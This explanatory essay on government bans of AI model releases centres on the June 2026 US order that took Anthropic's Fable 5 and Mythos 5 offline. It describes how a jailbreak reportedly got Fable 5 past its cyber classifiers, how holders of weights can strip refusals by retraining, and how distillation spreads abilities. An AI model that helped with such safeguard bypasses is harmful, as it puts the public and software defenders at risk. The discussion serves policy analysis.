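# Designing bans on specific AI model releases

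## What a ban on a model release prohibits

A ban on an AI model release legally prohibits making the model available to people outside the company that built it. A government can impose one before the release, to keep the model from reaching the public, or afterwards, to withdraw a model that people already use. In June 2026, for example, an order from the US Department of Commerce led the AI company Anthropic to take two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline worldwide for 18 days. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

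An AI model is harder to define than a drug or a toy, because the term can mean a file of numbers, the online service that runs on that file, or the service together with the filters the company has added. A ban on one of these may not cover the others.

### Weights, service and safeguards

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are layers of small, connected processing units. Training adjusts the strength of each connection when the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). These strengths are the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them. Under the definition in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the weights and the network's design together make up the entire working model. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished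 weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

Most people never handle a model's weights. They use a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers and answers requests sent over the internet. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. An order against GPT-5 could let ChatGPT keep running on another model, and an order against ChatGPT could let OpenAI keep selling other companies access to GPT-5 for use in their own products.

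Some of a model's safeguards are in its weights and others are outside them. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which changes its weights. They also add classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and block the answer. A user of a hosted model faces both safeguards, but someone who holds the weights can run the model without classifiers and retrain it on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Developers have begun to train models to resist such tampering, but Bengio and colleagues report that it remains uncertain how well these defences work against real attackers.

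Users can sometimes jailbreak a hosted model, which means getting it to do what its safeguards exist to prevent, often through the wording of a request. Anthropic's external bug bounty before the release of Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. A government that permits a model only with its safeguards on therefore has to decide how much jailbreaking it will accept.

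Safeguards can make two products built on the same model perform very differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes them as configurations of a single model with the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. When a classifier detects a risky request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software, with the relevant safeguards lifted. In more than 95% of Fable sessions, no classifier intervenes and the two products perform almost identically. But on cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 does much better. Anthropic also planned a version for biomedical researchers with the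 biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on. In September 2026, it released the successor model in the same two forms as Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

An order against Fable 5 alone would remove the product with more safeguards and leave Mythos 5, which has fewer. An order against the weights they share would also take the model away from the people using it to repair software. A rule based on dangerous capability has to specify which configuration counts, because officials who test Mythos 5 will get a different result from those who test Fable 5.

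### Forms of release, and which of them a developer can reverse

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four forms of release matter most for a ban.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | What the developer can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | The developer | All further use |
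| Selected partners, hosted | Organisations the developer has vetted | The developer or its cloud provider | All further use, partner by partner |
| Public hosted access | Anyone who signs up, through an app or their own software | The developer or its cloud provider | All further use, though users keep the answers they have |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Everyone who has downloaded them | Almost nothing |

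A ban on release does not have to cover internal use. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody. Under that definition, a company could keep using a banned model for its own research. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* that some of the most serious future risks might come from this kind of internal use.

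A government can step in early, when a developer releases a model to selected partners. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give officials access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

While the weights stay on the provider's servers, the developer can tighten the filters, close an account or shut down the service. But these measures can't take back what users have already obtained, such as attack software or a large stock of answers.

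Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so the developer loses control of them on release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) treats that release as the critical boundary because people can then copy, alter and redistribute the weights without the developer seeing it. File hosts such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person can still find the file elsewhere or may already have it on disk.

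Limiting downloads to approved researchers gives only partial control over who has the model. Solaiman judges it unreliable as a technical mechanism because any recipient can pass the file on, though it still creates some obstacle. Weights can also leak when a model is only hosted. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of model theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

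### Derived models and distillation

A derived model is made from another model by training the original further on new examples (fine-tuning), compressing it to run on smaller machines, merging it with a second model, or training a new model on its answers.

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and it matters for hosted models because it requires no access to the weights. The distiller sends the stronger "teacher" model many questions and trains a "student" model to imitate the replies. This can be cheap. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones, and a case at the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which the fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting the student's original training. Distillation alone cannot advance the frontier, because it needs an existing teacher, but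 it can spread an ability that a company meant to keep on its own servers. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for distillation attempts for this reason.

Whether a ban on a model also covers models derived from it depends on the ban's wording, and enforcing it against a derivative requires proof of where that model came from. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes methods for inferring which base model a variant descends from, and for marking weights so that copies remain identifiable after modification. Bengio and colleagues treat the durability of such techniques as an open problem, so an official who suspects that a new model is a banned one under another name may be unable to prove it.

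### Naming the model or setting a threshold

A named ban identifies one or more particular models. For example, the licence requirement in the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", as quoted in Harvard Law Review.

A threshold rule applies to any model above a stated level of capability, training compute or risk, whoever builds it. The U.S. Senate bill uses a compute threshold. It would forbid deploying any system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations unless its developer takes part in a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, shown by testing. The White House order asks the director of the National Security Agency to set one for cyber capabilities, but it does not prohibit models that exceed the threshold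 and disclaims any mandatory licensing.

Either kind of ban must also specify the conduct it forbids. Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on the weights, on the dangerous content a model can produce, and on any access to the running model. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so an export control on the weights alone would hardly affect them. It would mainly affect the developer's own foreign employees, some of whom may be best able to fix the problem that worried the government.

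### Four tests of a ban

The tests used from here on are coverage, enforcement, durability and legitimacy.

A ban should cover the models and uses it is meant to stop, and no others. It can be too narrow, letting a derived model escape because it has a new name, or too broad, covering a harmless research model because it used a lot of computing power.

Every ban obliges some party to act, such as a developer, cloud provider, app store or file host. This party is the ban's enforcement point, and it must be able to do what the ban requires. For a hosted model, the developer is the obvious choice. After an open-weight release, the developer no longer controls access, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* identifies distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy the model as the main remaining points of control.

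A ban's durability is how long it keeps serving its purpose. People may find a way around the ban, or another developer may release an equally capable model that the ban does not cover, which would defeat its purpose without breaking any rule.

These questions have precedents in export control. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, selects items partly by whether they can be specified clearly and objectively, whether states can control their export effectively, and whether they are available from countries outside the group. The U.S. Code requires officials who identify emerging technologies for control to consider the technology's development abroad, the likely effect of controls on its development in the United States, and how well controls limit its spread.

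A ban is legitimate if the people bound by it and the public both have reason to accept it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that more extraordinary interventions should require stronger justification. Some developers accept bans in principle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days before the June order that government should have the power to block a model that third-party assessment finds unacceptably risky, but he wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". His company had an obvious interest in that protection, but the demand is reasonable, and Rozenshtein similarly calls for Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

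Meeting one test can make another harder to meet. A broad definition covers more derived models but also binds more people who pose no danger. A secret order that takes effect immediately leaves people little time to evade it or to contest the evidence.

### What it means for a ban to hold

A ban meant to give defenders time succeeds if people who would misuse the dangerous ability can't get it until the defenders have finished their work. Suppose defenders need six months to repair the software that a new model could attack, and another developer is four months from releasing a comparable model. A ban on the first model would fail even if everyone obeyed it, because attackers could use the second model two months before the repairs were finished.

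The time needed depends on the danger. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that cyber defenders may have needed only a few weeks' lead in the case of Mythos, because software companies could use the model privately to find and patch their own flaws. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting disease outbreaks take far longer, so a delay of a few weeks may be close to useless against biological risks.

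A permanent ban is much harder to make work, because it must keep the capability out of reach indefinitely. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes the cost of training the very best model, which keeps rising, from the cost of reaching any given level of performance, which drops quickly once somebody has reached it. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done only a couple of years later on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of capability, so enforcing a permanent ban on models that can do it would require monitoring ever smaller machines and ever more people. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise find that restricting how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it impedes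 beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

Toner instead proposes treating the gap between the frontier and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society can prepare. She supports targeted restrictions that lengthen it, but concedes that it may still prove too short if AI advances very fast. The buffer is already short. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. A permanent ban on a named model could therefore stop everyone from running its weights and still leave the same ability available as a free download. Toner is more hopeful about restrictions aimed at the frontier itself, because training the most capable systems still takes clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide.

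## The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The US order of June 2026 restricted two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), Fable 5 was briefly the most powerful AI model widely available to consumers. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards. The order was in force from 12 to 30 June, and access to the two models was restored at different times.

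| 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | Vetted partners |
| Night of 12 June to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions on a list the government had approved |
| From 1 July | The general public | The listed institutions, with talks continuing about others |

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

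On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to a group of large companies, including Amazon, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. It hoped to offer models this capable to everyone once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers.

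The list of partners soon caused friction with the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked it to. The White House told Axios that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the order, after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos (*They screwed us*, Axios, 2026). According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was also pressing for emergency export controls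 before Fable 5 came out, and therefore before the jailbreak that triggered them.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned date several times and that officials had not objected.

### The letter and the shutdown

That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' models.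 Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 pm Eastern Time that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

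The letter arrived at 5:21 pm. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints a report by Bloomberg, which saw a copy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches and gave no reason for the restriction. This was an is-informed letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs an export licence. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter explained how to apply for a licence and would stay in force until the department revised or withdrew it in another letter.

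Under the order's terms, Americans in the United States could have kept using both models. But US export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. Blocking connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to establish every user's nationality, and it had no reliable way to do that in real time. The order also took effect immediately, so there was no time to build a check. By about 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived, Anthropic had disabled both models for all customers.

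The rule also covered Anthropic's own staff, so foreign employees lost the right to work with the models they had helped build. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that night that the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were still available. Competing models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also stayed available. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would need to go through the administration.

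The shutdown was a large disruption. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in the month and were using it to find and repair flaws in their own software. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

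### The government's account

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, gave the fullest public explanation from the government's side. He posted it on X on 13 June and said it was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) gives Sacks's version of events. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, although it presented itself as a safety-first company and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as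 a cyberweapon. He rejected the argument that the jailbreak was minor because he considered any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious. He wrote that the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. He also denied that the order was connected to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

Senior White House officials similarly told Politico that the export controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, and Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision, as Fortune (2026) recounts. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

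The White House may have had a second motive. It acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Such a group could have used the model's answers for distillation. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the jailbreak. If this suspicion did contribute to the order, patching Fable 5 could not have resolved it, because Fable's filters don't affect who can use Mythos.

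### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, describes a much smaller problem. According to the company, it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers.

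By the end of the month, Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon, and had run its own tests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do this too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

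Anthropic did not deny that Amazon had bypassed a safeguard, but said the bypass was harmless. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within this margin, which the classifier should have blocked, but the answer would do little for an attacker, whereas a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities. Anthropic considered Amazon's finding a minor jailbreak.

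Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security company Luta Security, also read Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the kind of questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a neutral reviewer chosen by both sides. But several people familiar with Amazon's concerns gave Axios a consistent account, saying the jailbreak allowed Fable 5 to write "proofs of concept", which security teams often use to understand and repair a flaw (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)).

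### Weighing the two accounts

Anthropic's account of the jailbreak's severity is better supported than the government's. The company named the models it tested and stated what each could do, while the government's letter gave no reasons and Sacks offered no technical detail. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic's comparison covers only the results in Amazon's report, so it cannot rule out that somebody could have developed the same technique into something more dangerous.

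The two accounts of the alleged refusal are closer than they seem. Anthropic has not claimed that it offered to withdraw Fable 5 on Friday afternoon. Its officials argued that the jailbreak was simple, worked on other models and revealed no flaw in the safety systems. Sacks could call that a refusal even if Anthropic considered it a disagreement about the facts. Anthropic eventually dealt with the technique by training a new classifier, which it could hardly have done in 90 minutes. If its account of the deadline is right, the only practical way to meet the request to "fix or withdraw" was to withdraw the model.

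### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, who met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. By the next day the talks were deadlocked. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick and other officials in the days before the first concession. Amodei took a hands-off role, which people familiar with the talks said helped reduce friction.

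On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor put the list at more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. Partners abroad had to wait. Lutnick said in the letter, which Axios also saw, that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" of the models, meaning the risk of the models reaching people who should not have them, and that appropriate safeguards were in place for these partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He left the restrictions on Fable 5 as they were.

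Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it and could remove any user from the list. With Fable 5, the government had to rely on classifiers to stop dangerous requests from anyone in the world, and it had come to doubt those classifiers.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. His letter, which Reuters saw, said Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" and to work with the government, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. According to the law firm Steptoe, the conditions were that Anthropic look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

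Anthropic published a longer list of commitments the same day:

- Government partners will get early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
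- It will set up dedicated teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic says these commitments reflect both existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic conceded because of the order. The company had already been working with government testers for nearly two years.

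It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could obtain it. Going by Anthropic's test results, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have argued on 12 June about specific criteria rather than about whether the jailbreak was "serious".

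The order named both models, but it ended after a change to the filters around one of them, Fable 5. The main technical change before Fable 5's return was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Steptoe's columnist, who had already had trouble getting Fable 5 to answer patent questions involving pharmaceutical products, found it "even touchier" afterwards, though that is one user's impression.

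Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's apps and developer platform, and the company said it would restore access through outside cloud providers as quickly as possible. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It had planned a wider launch but limited it at the government's request. The government sent no letter imposing a licence and set no penalty for going ahead with the wider launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company shared the participants' names with the government. The government individually approved each of the roughly 20 participants, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad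 GPT-5.6 rollout*.

OpenAI had rated the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its safety framework. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI accepted the limits as the best route to a broad release within weeks, but objected to them as a long-term default because they kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and cyber defenders.

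CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and the model went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed that account, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointing out that the executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

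The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. One person familiar with the Anthropic order had told Axios that it was in practice a licensing regime, because companies would no longer defy the White House. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI limited its release under pressure from the administration. The request delayed public access for almost as long as the order had interrupted it, but it did less damage because nobody yet depended on GPT-5.6.

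### Whether the shutdown reduced any risk

The order cut off every customer's access to both models by the end of the evening, which is about as fast as anyone could expect a ban on a hosted model to work. Whether this made anyone safer depends on what an attacker could still do without Fable 5.

Taking the models offline probably did not change what people could do with the technique that Amazon found. If Anthropic's tests are right, models that stayed online could still produce every result in the report. Danny Jenkins, a security executive, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model in a demonstration that same week to "completely ransomware a machine".

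A better argument for the shutdown is that it stopped the public from finding and using new jailbreaks while Fable 5 was offline. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal one. But nobody knows how likely the public was to find one in those 18 days, and Anthropic reported on 30 June that no universal jailbreak had been found. The model then returned to the public with one improved classifier aimed at one known technique, so the order delayed the danger from most other jailbreaks by less than three weeks.

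The order also cut the defenders off from Mythos 5. The listed US institutions lost access for two weeks, and partners abroad lost it for longer. This interrupted the repairs that would have made a short delay worthwhile. Restricting only Fable 5 would have avoided the interruption, but it would not have addressed the suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos.

The order's most useful results may be the new classifier and the closer cooperation with government testers, both of which outlasted it. The threat of losing its best product surely gave Anthropic a reason to move quickly, but it is less clear that the models had to be offline. OpenAI accepted weeks of government testing without an order, and Anthropic could have trained the same classifier while Fable 5 was still running.

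Measuring the effect would require knowing whether anyone had misused Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June. Anthropic keeps all traffic to the two models for 30 days for safety purposes, so it could have checked whether anyone besides Amazon's researchers had used the technique. Its 30 June account does not include the result of any such search. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that nobody had told it of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but three days after release is little time to notice one. If a China-linked group had been using Mythos, the shutdown would have stopped it from sending further requests but left it with every answer it had already received.

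## Choosing between a named model and a threshold

A government that wants to keep a dangerous AI model off the market can name the model or describe the kind of model it objects to. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by name. If it had instead restricted every model above a certain level of cyber ability, it would have had to publish that level, and other developers could have checked whether their models exceeded it.

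Lawmakers face a similar choice whenever they decide how specific a law should be. Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules versus Standards* contrasts a fixed speed limit with a ban on driving at excessive speed. The speed limit is a rule, which tells drivers in advance how fast they may go. The ban on excessive speed is a standard, and a court decides afterwards how fast was too fast. Kaplow argues that rules take more effort to write but less to follow and apply, so they are worth writing when the same situation comes up often.

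A named ban decides a single case, and the officials who issue it don't have to describe in general terms what they object to. That suits a rare emergency. But developers now release frontier models every few months, so officials who rely on named bans have to keep making the same kind of decision. AI changes so quickly, however, that a numerical threshold written into law this year may be badly wrong in two years.

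### How the two forms compare

A named ban is quicker to impose than a threshold. The Commerce Department sent its June letter the day after Amazon's chief executive raised the jailbreak with officials. A threshold takes months to write, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate developers of the most advanced models, would require at least 180 days between publishing a new threshold and applying it. Once in force, however, a threshold applies to each new model without anyone having to gather evidence and sign an order. This matters most for open-weight models, because an order issued even a day after release is too late.

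Developers can plan around a threshold, especially one based on compute. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) points out that models usually differ so much in compute that a developer will know whether its model crosses the threshold. A capability threshold gives less warning, because the developer has to build the model before anyone can test it. A named ban gives no warning and unsettles companies that have received no letter, such as OpenAI before its limited release of GPT-5.6.

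A named ban leaves equally capable rivals on the market unless officials name them too. In June, the administration said that any other model at Mythos's level would also have to go through it. This was in effect a capability threshold, but officials had not published it, so nobody outside government could check whether they were applying it evenly.

Naming a model also singles out a company, which invites suspicion of favouritism. David Sacks had to deny that the June order was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A general rule is easier to defend, but lawmakers can also tailor one to particular companies. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Those thresholds exempt smaller companies, and a legislator could change them to exempt a particular large one, though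 the public could see the change and ask for the reason.

Developers can evade both forms. A developer can answer a named ban by releasing a slightly different model under a new name, unless the order also covers successors and derivatives. Under a compute threshold, a developer can reduce the amount of compute that the regulator counts. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques for reaching frontier ability below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and spending more computation on each answer. Developers also use these techniques for ordinary commercial reasons, so a company may fall below a threshold without trying to evade it. Weil and colleagues still consider training compute difficult to game, because it contributes so much to what a model can do.

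Named bans go out of date at the next release. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models the company considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic added Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, versions 5.1 of both on 31 August, and versions 5.2 on 9 November. If the June order had stayed in force and officials had not extended it to new models, it would have missed Anthropic's newest models after 80 days. Thresholds also go out of date, but this is harder to notice.

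### Why lawmakers start with compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that it is the most suitable measure for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny. It correlates with ability and risk, and it is a number that outsiders can verify. A developer can also estimate it before training, from the number of chips it plans to use and how long they will run. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest that developers notify the EU when they commit the resources for the main training run, before the model exists.

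Existing laws and proposals set the line at very different levels:

| Law or proposal | Threshold in operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and safety duties |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ | Reports for every developer, with audits for the larger ones |
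| Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill | 10²⁶ | No deployment outside a federal testing programme |
| MIRI's proposal | 10²⁴ | No training at all |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes the lowest threshold. Its proposal, set out in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, would also require approval for training runs above 10²² operations. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, the legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". Training with more than 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption that it does, and a model can also meet the test in other ways.

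Bengio and colleagues report that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and that compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, developers cross the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds in about 17 months.

Most of these laws use compute as a first filter to decide which developers have to report or test. Weil and colleagues recommend using compute this way and complementing it with capability tests, because the tests track risk more closely but are harder to define and carry out. Lawmakers can accept a fairly crude measure in a filter, since the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake loses some time and money on paperwork. The same measure would be unacceptable as the sole ground for a ban, because a mistake would deprive the public of the product.

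### What training compute leaves out

Developers increasingly improve models after pre-training, the main training run. In post-training, they use examples and trial and error to teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that a computing operation used for reasoning training doesn't add the same amount of ability as one used for pre-training. Two models trained with the same total number of operations can therefore differ greatly in ability.

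Lawmakers disagree with some experts about whether a compute threshold should count training done after pre-training. *Training Compute Thresholds* advised counting pre-training alone, partly because remeasuring a model after every change would be impractical. The FRONTIER Act also counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and other substantial modifications. The bill's approach suits current models better, because reasoning training accounts for a growing part of their capability. But it requires developers to keep a running total, and an update could push a model over the threshold months after its release.

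A threshold that counts all training compute, including fine-tuning, still doesn't catch every dangerous change. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone could retrain a model to help with attacks and barely change its total compute.

Distillation creates a larger gap. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. If a modern developer could do as well with a teacher that took 10²⁶ operations to train, the student would need only 3 × 10²⁴. The FRONTIER Act's definition of training compute does not mention compute used for a teacher model, so the student would fall far below the threshold.

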